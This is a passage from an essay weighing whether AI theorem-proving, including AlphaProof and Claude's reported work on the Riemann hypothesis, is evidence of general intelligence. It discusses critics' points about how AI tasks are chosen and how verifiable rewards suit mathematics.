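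Lawrence's complaint about vague definitions is harder to answer. Someone has to decide which tasks count, and he thinks AI researchers choose tasks that intellectuals admire, such as chess, Go and translation. His counterexample is the no-look pass of the American football quarterback Patrick Mahomes, a feat of intelligence on which he thought AI had made little progress. A definition limited to cognitive tasks may exclude the pass, but it would then also exclude much of what human brains do.

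Mathematics is another subject that intellectuals admire, and it is unusually well suited to AI. Yang-Hui He attributes part of the recent progress to training that rewards results a computer can verify, a task for which Lean is ideal. Yudkowsky, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". That includes a lot of programming and engineering, but much less obviously teaching or nursing, where no program can check the result.

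The theorems are therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, and the kind of system that proved them is better evidence. DeepMind built AlphaProof specifically for mathematics, whereas Claude, which worked on the Riemann hypothesis two years later, also writes software and answers everyday questions.
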